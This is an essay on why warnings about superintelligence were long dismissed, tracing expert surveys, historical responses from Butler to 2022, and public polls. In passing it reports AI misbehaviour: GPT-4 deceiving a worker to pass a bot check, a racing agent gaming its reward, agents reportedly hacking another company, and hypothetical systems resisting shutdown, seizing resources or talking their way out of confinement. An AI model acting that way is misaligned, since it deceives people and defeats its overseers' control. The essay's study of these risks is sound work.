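# Why warnings about superintelligence were dismissed

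## What was warned of, and what counts as dismissing a warning

Superintelligence usually means an artificial intelligence (AI) system that is much better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Nobody has built one yet. Since the 1950s, mathematicians, computer scientists and writers have warned that its builders may be unable to control it, and that people could then lose control of the world or be killed. Philosophers call the risk of human extinction, or of humanity permanently losing control over its future, an existential risk.

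For most of that time, few scientists, officials or voters acted on the warning, and people who study the matter disagree about why. Some point to how people judge disasters that have never happened. Others point to a settled assumption that humans will stay at the top, the difficulty of fearing something without a body, or the influence of money, careers and politics. A simpler explanation is that the doubters had good reasons. Choosing among these explanations requires knowing exactly what people were told and which of their responses count as dismissal.

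### The warning, premise by premise

The argument starts from the possibility that machines come to exceed humans at most intellectual tasks. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is one such task, so a machine that outdid people at it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He called this an "intelligence explosion". Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), a think-tank commentary for policymakers, treats this loop as the key step from human-level systems to superintelligent ones. Machines could also surpass humans without an explosion, since ordinary progress would reach the same place later. The timing is a matter of opinion. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey from the autumn of 2023 that asked researchers when unaided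 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The pooled answers gave an even chance by 2047. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than humans two years after they reach that level, and a 60% chance that they would be after thirty years.

The warning is also that a very capable machine may pursue goals nobody intended. If it did only what people meant it to do, it would be little danger. This requires neither malice nor consciousness, because people can state a goal badly and get what they stated. Brookings gives the example of a program that researchers trained on a computer racing game with points as the reward; it learned to go round in circles collecting points and never won the race. In another test, researchers told GPT-4, a language model, to hire a human to get it past a check designed to keep out bots,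 and it did so by pretending to be a person with poor eyesight. A larger case came in the summer of 2026, when about 700 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) inside OpenAI hacked into another company to solve a problem, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Researchers had expected behaviour of this general sort. When Grace and colleagues asked them about the most advanced systems of 2043, 82.3% thought it likely or very likely that at least some would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals.

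The system's ability then makes the mistake hard to correct. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's well-known illustration, a superintelligent system has the goal of making paper clips and takes resources from everything else. When people try to stop it, it has a reason to prevent them, because being stopped would mean fewer paper clips. Nobody needs to program the system to preserve itself, because survival is useful for almost any goal. So is control over one's surroundings, which is why the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio singles out subgoals of this kind as the dangerous ones. The better the system is at planning, the less likely people are to succeed in switching it off. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 were most doubtful about this part of the argument. Of the eleven traits in the survey, "take actions to attain power" was the only one whose median answer fell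 below an even chance.

The warning differs from ordinary worries about faulty software because the predicted result could be permanent. Engineers usually learn from failures, and they can do so because people are still in charge afterward. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes Paul Christiano, who researches alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want. Christiano now sees "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" in the very near term.

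Every premise contains a "may", so the argument yields a probability rather than a firm prediction. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives the four premises probabilities of 80%, 50%, 40% and 60%, each assuming that the earlier ones hold. The product is a little under 10%. Michael Shermer, founder of the Skeptics Society, doubts doomsday scenarios because they involve a long sequence of ifs, and the failure of any one cancels the conclusion. He is right about the structure, but in this example the chance that all four premises hold is still nearly one in ten. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021), where Shermer's remark appears, replies in effect that there is more than one such sequence. Errors in design, errors in training and deliberate malice are separate routes to a dangerous system, and each added route raises the total probability.

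### How far AI researchers disagree

Experts disagree widely about the existential risk from AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) records an estimate of 99% from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, and one of effectively zero from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind today's systems. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that "we all die" at about 50%, while Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, says more than 10% within a decade.

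Named individuals are poor evidence of what a field believes, because journalists seek out people with striking views. The broadest survey evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has questioned AI researchers in four rounds since 2016. For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues gathered answers from 2,778 people who had published at six leading venues. They asked 1,321 of them for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. The median answer was 5%, and a minority of very high answers pulled the mean up to 16.2%. A related question asked how good or bad the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence would be, and the median researcher gave a 5% probability to an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020)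 reports that the median in the 2016 survey was also 5%.

AI Impacts published a further round in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, the median on the general question had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. Across all the wordings, 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to the worst outcomes, and 26% gave at least 25%. The doubled median probably overstates the change. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a modest shift near the middle can move the median from 5% to 10%, and the mean rose by only about two points. There were also still sceptics. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the 25th percentile of a survey from the same month as 1%.

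These figures are not very reliable. In 2023, a separate group of 661 researchers answered a version of the question that named human inability to control advanced AI as the cause of the catastrophe. Their median answer was 10%, twice the median for the broader question, even though loss of control is only one of the ways AI could end in catastrophe and so cannot be more probable than all of them together. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked the question. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the AI Impacts framing on related grounds. About 15% of those invited replied in 2023 and 10% in 2024, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented. The surveys support only the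 modest conclusion that a large share of the people who publish AI research do not regard the danger as negligible and have no agreed method for putting a number on it.

### Four forms of dismissal

A person can turn a warning aside without thinking it false. Four invented listeners show the range.

- **Disbelief.** A chemist hears the argument and answers that a computer only follows instructions, and will no more take over than her dishwasher will.
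- **Deferral.** An adviser to a minister agrees that machines may one day outthink people, writes "look at again in 2060" on the memo, and files it.
- **Low priority.** The director of a charity accepts a one-in-twenty chance of catastrophe and spends the year's money on malaria nets, because children are dying of malaria now.
- **Ridicule.** A radio host brings on a computer scientist to the music of a killer-robot film and asks him whether his toaster is plotting.

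Here, "dismissal" describes a response without implying that it was wrong. The chemist might have read everything on the subject and be right, and the charity director might be spending her money well.

Real responses often mix the forms. Brookings combined deferral with low priority when it called the danger real in principle, said there was "plenty of time" to deal with it, and advised policymakers to put most of their effort into more urgent harms. It also combined deferral with ridicule by repeating a remark attributed to the AI researcher Andrew Ng, that worrying about existential risk might be like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Ridicule on its own is also easy to find. Yampolskiy compiled a long list of words that critics had used for the concern and the people who voice it, including "crypto-religious", "technopanic" and "AI weenies". Müller and Bostrom (2016) wrote in *Future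 Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that one reason they polled experts was that people in some quarters ignored the issue or considered it science fiction.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who has spent years presenting the problem to technical audiences, sorts their objections a little differently, into denial, deflection and the instant solution. Denial is the same as disbelief. Deflection includes calling the problem low priority, insoluble or better left unmentioned. The instant solution ("can't we just put it in a box?") also belongs with disbelief, because someone who offers it is rejecting the premise that a very capable system would be hard to correct.

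The distinctions matter because an explanation that fits one form of dismissal may not fit another. If people cannot take an unprecedented disaster seriously, that might explain the chemist's response, but not that of the charity director, who takes the disaster seriously and has chosen whom to help first. Deferral depends on a date, so it ought to weaken as the date approaches. Between the 2016 and 2024 rounds of the AI Impacts survey, the year by which researchers gave machines even odds of outdoing people at every task moved from 2061 to 2042. If the adviser's memo stays in its file anyway, the date was never the real reason for deferring. Ridicule makes no claim that anyone could check, so an explanation of it has to cover its social use: who laughs, in front of whom, and what happens to a colleague who doesn't join in.

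AI researchers can consider a danger serious without making it a priority. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues summarised Russell's argument that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want", and asked respondents how important the problem was. Some 54% called it very important or one of the most important in the field, but on the whole respondents did not think it more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI. Portfolio mentions another study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which just 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. That study used a different sample and method, but its result is compatible with the survey's, since a person can put a danger at 10% and still worry more about something else.

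### Debunking explanations

Most accounts of why people dismissed the warning are debunking explanations, which attribute a belief to causes that have little to do with whether it is true. Yampolskiy offers several for scepticism about AI risk. The salaries, funding and reputations of AI researchers and companies depend on unobstructed development. People in general also tend to think misfortune is less likely to happen to them than to others (optimism bias) and to read evidence as support for what they already think (confirmation bias).

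All of that may be correct without showing that the sceptics are wrong. The owner of a toll bridge has a motive for believing that it is sound, and it may be sound. But if he would call it safe whatever its condition, a traveller learns nothing from his assurance and has to inspect the bridge. Similarly, a successful debunking explanation gives us reason to disregard one group's opinion, but it doesn't change how likely the four premises are to be true.

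The Brookings commentary is a convenient test case because it discloses that Meta, a company that builds AI, is a donor to the institution. A hostile reader in July 2025 could have dismissed it on that ground alone. Later evidence has counted against its claim that improvements in AI had recently slowed. By March 2026, Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, could point to systems capable of winning the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade before forecasters had expected it. The performance of those systems would count against the claim even if Meta had never donated.

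The method works equally well on people who believe the warning. They have careers in AI safety, friends who share their view, and in some cases employers who may profit when the public thinks their product is immensely powerful. In an interview described in SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invites suspicion of herself because an AI laboratory pays her. Selection also matters. When Kestin and Soares polled people who had chosen to attend Soares's Harvard talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote, the median answer was already between 40% and 60% before anyone had spoken.

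Both sides can often use the same finding. Of the fifteen people at that talk who had heard only a little about the argument beforehand, nine raised their estimates afterwards and none lowered them. Believers will say that these people had never met the case before and found it strong, while sceptics will say that they were the easiest to sway. Grace and colleagues report that researchers who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher probabilities. This could be because thinking about the danger reveals it, or because people who are already frightened think about it more. Each side can also explain the other's view as ignorance. More than half of the researchers Grace and colleagues asked attributed other people's concerns about AI largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of the research, while *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that many AI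 experts had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety.

Explanations of dismissal are therefore about people, and evidence can help settle which best fits the record of how scientists, officials and the public responded. Whether these groups did dismiss the warning also needs checking. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes a poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, though some may have had their jobs in mind. In the latest AI Impacts round, which asked researchers about extinction and disempowerment, half put the chance of catastrophe at one in ten or more. Those researchers did not disbelieve the warning, whatever they did about it afterwards.

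## How scientists and the press received the warnings, 1863 to 2022

Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline of early ideas about AI risk begins with a letter published in *The Press* of Christchurch, New Zealand, on 13 June 1863. Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer who later became a novelist, wrote it under the name Cellarius. He had obtained Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after arriving in the colony, as *Babbage Meets Darwin* recounts, and had already written a dialogue about the book for the same paper.

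In *Darwin Among the Machines*, Butler described the lever, the wedge and the pulley as the primitive ancestors of a new kind of life. He argued that people took the place of natural selection by keeping the better designs, and that they were now giving machines the power to regulate themselves, which would do for machines what intellect had done for humans. He thought humans would eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans, and he called for every machine to be destroyed immediately.

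Butler was at least half joking, and his readers enjoyed the joke but did not take up the argument. When he worked the letter into *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel about a country that has got rid of its machines, some reviewers assumed he was trying to make Darwin look absurd, and he complained about this in the preface to a later edition. A 1935 article in *The Press*, also headed *Darwin Among the Machines*, treated the letter as literary history, ranking it as his most notable contribution to the paper and tracing its ideas into the novel. If this reception was dismissal, it was closest to ridicule, which came from Butler himself.

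Alan Turing, the mathematician who had worked out the theory of the digital computer, took Butler seriously. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk from about 1951, he questioned the commonplace "You cannot make a machine to think for you." He proposed a machine that would learn from experience, as a child does. He argued that such machines would soon surpass their makers, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control," he concluded, citing Butler's *Erewhon*. In a second talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, which the BBC broadcast in May 1951, he called the danger remote but not astronomically remote. He said he could not comfort listeners, as speakers on the subject usually did, by naming some human quality that no machine could imitate.

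According to the editor's introduction to *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory (c.1951)*, Turing gave the first talk as a guest on *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio programme from Manchester in which a panel discussed the guest's ideas. The regular panellists included the mathematicians Max Newman and Peter Hilton and the philosopher Michael Polanyi. Much of the talk concerned whether a machine could think at all, and the editor singles out Turing's rebuttal of an objection from mathematics. In January 1952 the BBC brought him together with Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite, and they too argued about what counts as thinking. People who doubted that machines could think had no reason to ask who would be in charge. Turing had foreseen part of this, and had already used the name "heads in the sand" for the objection that thinking machines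 would be too dreadful to believe in.

### Wiener and Samuel

Norbert Wiener brought the warning to working scientists after his first attempt to reach newspaper readers had failed. He was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In 1949 the editor of *The New York Times* asked him for an essay on the coming machine age, and Wiener wrote that machines would do what people asked, not what they ought to ask. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* says the editor rejected one draft, then wanted to combine it with a second. Wiener thought this too much trouble and declined.

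Wiener did reach scientists with *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), an article based on a lecture he gave in Chicago in December 1959. He attacked a belief he found in "the man in the street", that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it, so people can always step in and change what it does. Wiener wrote that many people had therefore "pooh-poohed the dangers" and contradicted Butler.

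His evidence against the belief was a checkers (draughts) program that IBM had developed. It analyzed its past games and changed the weight it gave to each feature of a position. Its programmer had supplied the list of features, but the strategy was new, and after ten to twenty hours of play and training the program could beat its programmer.

Wiener accepted that people might eventually understand anything a machine did, but said they might not understand it until long after the machine had finished. Similarly, a driver whose car is moving too fast for him to react hits a wall before he can brake. Knowing how to stop a machine also doesn't help someone who can't tell that it needs to be stopped.

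Wiener also warned that a machine might be given the wrong purpose. The owner of a bottle factory who programs it for maximum output may go bankrupt with unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. A machine that learned to wage nuclear war would have to learn from war games, because real experience would wipe out humanity first. If the scoring rules of the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine could win on points at the expense of the country's survival. Wiener therefore wrote that people who start a machine they cannot interrupt had better be sure that its purpose is the one "which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". Even so, he expected the brain to stay ahead of machines at some level of reasoning for a long time.

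Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the checkers program, answered Wiener in *Science* on 16 September 1960, in an article subtitled "A Refutation". Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints the core of his reply in abridged form. Samuel argued that a machine has no will. Its apparent intentions are either those the programmer specified in advance or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by the programmer's rules. It will therefore do none of the things Wiener described until somebody has told it how to proceed. In his view, anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

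Samuel disbelieved the warning and gave reasons. Most of what he said was true of the computers of 1960. But Wiener's bottle factory has no will either. It ruins its owner by doing exactly what he specified, because he specified badly. Samuel's subsidiary intentions even explain fairly well how the trouble could start, since a machine that works out its own intermediate steps may take one that its programmer never considered. Wiener was partly to blame for the misunderstanding, because he had also compared intelligent machines to clever Greek slaves who ended up managing their Roman masters, which suggests a will.

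Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the leading AI researchers of the day, held the view that Samuel had treated as absurd. They thought that a person is no more or less determinate than a computer and that genes program people at birth. Burck (1964) reported their view in the *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?*, but relied mainly on Samuel to address the fear in the title. Samuel expected programmers to write programs that would instruct one machine to design a more powerful one. He thought people would remain in control because they would first have to understand how to give the instructions. He allowed one possible exception, a machine as complex as the brain, but thought that anyone building one was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

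Burck also suggested that the machine was out of reach because a copy of the brain would cost more than $1 quintillion, at five cents for each cell and one cent for each connection. But he gave the number of cells as 10 billion, with an average of 100 connections each. At those prices, the copy would cost about $10 billion, a hundred million times less than the printed total. That is well below the cost of the Apollo programme and within the budget of a government.

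*Fortune* did mention David Johnson and Arthur Kobler, who had warned in *Science* that people would let computers make decisions that nobody had properly defined, and that military systems would react too fast for the officers nominally in charge. Burck called this a one-sided case based on supposition, though he granted that it contained a valid point. He then argued that the existence of the warnings showed that people were unlikely to overlook them, which would make any published warning a reason for less concern.

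Newspapers reported both sides in 1960. The clippings that Freethink reproduces include "Machines That Think Held Evil" and, for Samuel's reply, a headline saying that IBM experts saw no threat. The clippings come from Pessimists Archive, a project about past panics over technology, which had a strong incentive to select lurid ones. Samuel kept to his position. *Artificial Intelligence* (Samuel, 1962), published in a social science journal, describes AI in its abstract as "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

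In 1981 the mathematician P. R. Masani asked Samuel to comment on a 1952 essay in which Wiener had thought computers too crude to have an independent will and had seen no great harm in them. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) praised this view as level-headed and described Wiener's later concern as an "almost paranoid obsession" with fears that had proved "largely unjustified". He also conceded that computers had progressed far beyond what Wiener had foreseen in 1952. In the papers he sent to Masani, Samuel (1981) guessed that this progress would have made Wiener more afraid. Samuel had answered Wiener's argument in 1960, but this time he attributed the concern to Wiener's state of mind. Wiener's fears had not come true by 1981, but they were about machines that operate "at a higher and higher psychological level", so they could not be tested on the computers of 1981.

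### Good and the meeting on Lake Como

I. J. Good (1962), who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, reasoned that the hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the intelligence of a baby would then cost many times more, and one with that of the baby Newton only a little more than that. Once the machine began designing its own successors, an "explosive development in science" would follow. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the article that named the intelligence explosion, turned the argument into a warning by adding a condition. An ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good found it "curious that this point is made so seldom outside of science fiction."

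Few academics took up the point. The philosopher David Chalmers wrote in *The Singularity* (2010) that Good's article was largely unappreciated at the time and that later discussion took place mostly outside universities. Good was hard to recognize as a critic because his article opened by saying that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. According to James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013), Good wrote in 1998 that he now suspected "survival" should be "extinction".

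One group of researchers did receive Good's article, as reading for a meeting about the dangers in June 1972 at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como in Italy. *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) reconstructs the meeting from archives. Donald Michie, who directed machine intelligence research at Edinburgh, chose the reading and the guests. He included Good's article but left out Wiener's article in *Science*. Of the ten men on his panel, only a Scottish banker came from outside the field.

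The group readily listed dangers, including loss of control over systems too complex to understand, new tools for "political megalomaniacs", and cut-throat international competition in machine intelligence. Michie also handed out a questionnaire on how serious the risk of an eventual machine takeover was. At the end the group signed a statement that the social consequences of computing were increasingly important and that machine intelligence needed more time to develop, but the statement didn't commit anyone to any action.

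This is a clear case of deferral, because the people who put off the problem had just described it. John McCarthy, who had given artificial intelligence its name, said it was "too early to speculate". Yet he also thought that programs could probably become more intelligent than people in every way, and that this might take five years or five hundred. Someone who thinks five years is possible has a weak case for waiting. McCarthy's other reason was that AI would help people foresee the effects of their policies. Powell calls the claim that it was too early disingenuous and attributes it partly to threatened research funding. Michie did want to continue. He asked for £4,000 for a two-year study and tried to hold a second conference in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but could not find enough money or participants.

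Michie also put his questionnaire to a larger group, and published answers from 67 British and American computer scientists in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973). According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, they divided roughly evenly between calling the risk of a takeover negligible and calling it substantial, while far fewer chose "overwhelming". They also split about evenly over whether human-level machines would take twenty years, fifty years or longer. So at least a large minority of respondents took the danger seriously, but hardly any of them are on record as having done anything about it.

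Open Philanthropy (2016), reviewing the history of AI forecasts, found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level machines even as a medium-term possibility, in part because the earlier optimism had embarrassed the field. Most researchers therefore had no reason to discuss losing control of such machines.

### Vinge, Joy and the AAAI panel

The next well-known warning came in March 1993, when Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, told a NASA-sponsored symposium that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. His paper, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, gave human extinction as one possible result. In response to the suggestion that people could simply lock such a machine up, Vinge asked his listeners to imagine themselves as prisoners who think a million times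 faster than their jailers and can only talk to them. Over the years, he argued, such a prisoner would surely come up with helpful advice that happened to set him free. Technology enthusiasts and other science-fiction writers adopted the idea of a "singularity", but, as Chalmers noted, academic philosophers and AI researchers paid it little attention for nearly two decades.

Bill Joy got a faster response in April 2000, when *Wired* published his essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*. Joy was chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a large computer company, so he was hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology. He feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might be able to copy themselves, and one accident or one malicious person could then do unlimited damage. He expected computers powerful enough for intelligent robots by about 2030. He proposed "relinquishment",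 meaning that researchers should give up certain lines of work altogether, a milder version of what Butler had asked for.

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher on technology and society, answered within weeks in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*. They argued that Joy had extrapolated from technology alone and ignored how society continually checks and redirects it. Genetically modified food, for example, had seemed unstoppable until consumers and governments resisted it. They added that nanotechnology of the kind Joy feared existed mainly on paper. This second objection is only a reason to postpone the concern, but the first is a real counter-argument, because it denies that a dangerous technology would advance without opposition. However, the resistance to modified food began with people who raised an alarm, as Joy was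 trying to do, and Brown and Duguid treated the likelihood of such resistance as a reason to doubt him.

Nearly fifty years after Wiener's article, the field organised a formal response. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society in the United States, convened a panel on long-term AI futures, which met at Asilomar in California in February 2009. The panel's report that summer recorded "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control, but still recommended more research on how to verify the behaviour of complex systems, to reduce unexpected outcomes. The panel's response was mostly disbelief, and it published too little of its reasoning for outsiders to test. *The New York Times* covered the meeting under the headline "Scientists Worry Machines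 May Outsmart Man", which was nearly the opposite of what the panel concluded.

### The reaction to Bostrom, Hawking and Musk

In 2014 the warning reached a mass audience. In May, the physicist Stephen Hawking wrote a newspaper article with Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, complaining mainly that people were putting off the problem. They compared this to getting a message from aliens due to arrive in a few decades and just telling them to call when they got here. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* became a bestseller that summer. Elon Musk, the head of the carmaker Tesla, said that developers of AI were "summoning the demon", and Hawking told the BBC in December that full AI could end the human race.

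The best-known reply came in March 2015 from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, who compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He allowed that killer robots might exist in the distant future, but argued that nobody can do useful work on a problem so far away. He was deferring the problem, though the remark spread as a joke and most people who repeat it leave out the argument. Russell later proposed a different comparison, in which people are already planning to move the whole human race to Mars and nobody has asked what they will breathe.

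The two comparisons differ on whether research done before the machines exist can make them safer, which is a question of fact. Ng's side had a good argument, since engineers in 2015 did not know what a human-level system would look like. Russell's side could answer that the problem of stating a purpose correctly does not depend on the design. Russell (2014) had made this case in *Of myths and moonshine* against the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who regarded the fear of AI as a myth. Russell described the danger of a machine that pursues a badly stated aim very well, which Wiener had illustrated with bottles fifty-four years earlier.

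Other critics targeted the people who gave the warning. In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, awarded its annual Luddite prize to "alarmists" who predicted an AI apocalypse, and named Musk and Hawking among them. The original Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s. The label described Musk poorly, since his fortune came from technology companies, but the prize attracted attention. The psychologist Steven Pinker made a more serious complaint, that people who predict an AI disaster are projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. In a later essay on Wiener, Pinker praised him for a different sentence, which located the danger in what people make of the machine.

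In September 2016, a panel of AI researchers reported on what AI might do by 2030. The panel was part of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a long-term project at Stanford University that Horvitz had helped to found. The panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". It wrote that machines with long-term goals of their own did not exist and that nobody was likely to develop them in the near future. But Bostrom had not said that the threat was imminent, and a study of the years to 2030 could hardly rule out a later one.

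Oren Etzioni, who directed the Allen Institute for AI, a research laboratory in Seattle, thought Bostrom's surveys with Vincent Müller had relied on unrepresentative groups, so he ran his own poll. He sent Bostrom's definition of superintelligence to 193 distinguished researchers whom the AAAI, an AI society, had elected as fellows, and asked when they thought it would be achieved. He received 80 replies.

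| Answer | Share | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni added the last two rows together and reported that 92.5% of the fellows placed superintelligence "beyond the foreseeable horizon". *MIT Technology Review* published his article under the title *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*, although he had not asked the fellows whether it was a threat. A fellow who expected superintelligence in 2045 and thought it would probably kill everyone had to tick the third row, and Etzioni counted that fellow as unworried. In the poll, a quarter of this distinguished group rejected the first premise of the warning outright, and the other three-quarters accepted it. The article quoted some fellows anonymously, including one who called Bostrom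 "a professional scare monger".

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Russell replied in the same magazine that November. They objected that Etzioni had answered a question about danger with figures about dates, and that Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on superintelligence arriving soon. They also pointed out that Müller and Bostrom had asked about outcomes in the survey Etzioni criticised. More than half of the respondents gave at least a 15% chance that human-level machines would turn out badly or extremely badly for humanity. Etzioni's doubts about who had answered that survey were fair, but his own poll couldn't settle them because he hadn't asked about outcomes.

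### Deferral, silence and refutation

Refutations are rare in this history. Samuel in 1960 and Brown and Duguid in 2000 each argued that a particular warning was mistaken, and the AAAI panel might count as a third case. The Serbelloni group, Ng, the AI100 panel and Etzioni did not dispute the conclusion but placed it further in the future. Good and Vinge received little academic response of any kind for many years. On this rough count, there were six cases of deferral or silence and three of refutation.

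The true imbalance is probably larger, because a count of famous episodes overrepresents warnings that somebody answered. A scientist who read Good in 1965 and never responded left no record of it. Such silence is hard to interpret, since some of those readers may have thought the argument absurd, while others may have agreed with it but not known what to do.

Committees seem especially likely to leave a danger for later. The Serbelloni group and the AI100 panel both needed wording that all their members would accept, and people who disagree about whether a danger is real can usually agree that it isn't urgent. Samuel wrote only for himself, so he was free to say that Wiener was wrong.

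People also kept putting off the problem after the predicted dates had passed. About a third of Michie's respondents in 1972 expected human-level machines within about twenty years. In 2016, two-thirds of the fellows Etzioni surveyed placed superintelligence more than twenty-five years away. Those who waited can fairly say they were right, because no such machine had arrived by 1992 or by 2016. But neither Ng nor the AI100 panel said when it would stop being too early to work on the problem.

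Wiener, Joy, Hawking and Musk all made headlines with their warnings, and each was already famous for something else. Their arguments were no stronger than those of Good or Vinge, whom the public hardly knew. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a small charity concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter on AI that thousands of people signed, many of them AI researchers. The signatories called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and mentioned possible "pitfalls", but not extinction. Musk gave $10 million for the research, and that summer the institute awarded grants to 37 projects.

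By 2022 many researchers in the field had come to take the warnings seriously. For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed 480 people who worked on language-processing software, months before ChatGPT made such software famous. About 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

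## What the public has believed about the danger

Pollsters seldom asked ordinary people about superintelligence before 2023. An exception is *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*, which Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published in January 2019. The polling company YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults for them in June 2018. Respondents rated how good or bad it would be for humanity to have machines that could do almost every economically relevant task better than a typical person. About 12% answered "extremely bad", an option that mentioned possible human extinction, and another 22% expected the machines to be bad on balance. Only 26% expected a good outcome.

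Pessimists therefore outnumbered optimists four years before ChatGPT. The 12% probably understates how many people took extinction seriously, because each respondent could choose only one outcome. Someone who thought extinction was possible, but a mildly good result was more likely, would have chosen the latter. Most respondents also did not think these machines were far off. The median respondent gave a 54% chance that they would exist by 2028.

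### Concern in 2023

In *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception*, Mandel (2023) argued that experts and the public agreed AI was a pressing existential risk, and that the perceived risk was rising faster than for nuclear war or climate change. His evidence for the rise came from Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events. Between November 2022 and July 2023, their combined estimate of when an AI catastrophe would happen, assuming one happened this century, moved from July 2050 to August 2038. But only 121 people had contributed to the later estimate, and people who join a forecasting site are not typical of the public.

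To describe what non-experts believed, Mandel relied on a study by Karger and colleagues. In it, 912 college graduates put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 2%, and AI experts put it at 3%. He inferred that both groups considered AI the greatest global danger, but he gave no figures for how the graduates rated the other dangers.

YouGov began with a three-question poll of 20,810 adults. The last question asked how concerned they were "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race", and 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, or 46% in all. Critics objected that the first two questions had put people in a gloomy mood. One asked whether AI would overtake human intelligence, and the other mentioned an open letter warning of "profound risks to society and humanity". YouGov then asked Americans to rate nine dangers that April, and AI came fifth.

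YouGov therefore ran a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens from 7 to 11 April. It dropped the question about machine intelligence, moved the one about the letter later, and let people answer that AI could not possibly end the human race. It also asked about eight other possible causes of extinction. The share concerned about AI was again 46%, and only 10% called extinction by AI impossible. More people were concerned about nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%).

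The second poll also contained an inconsistency like the one in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. When YouGov asked about the end of the human race in general, before naming any cause, 43% of people were at least somewhat concerned, slightly fewer than were concerned about AI alone. YouGov attributed this to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a specific story more believable than the general event it belongs to. Some of the concern in such polls therefore probably arises because the pollster suggested the cause. A commenter in *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, also thought the wording of the concern question was likely to bias the results, but accepted that YouGov was a reputable pollster.

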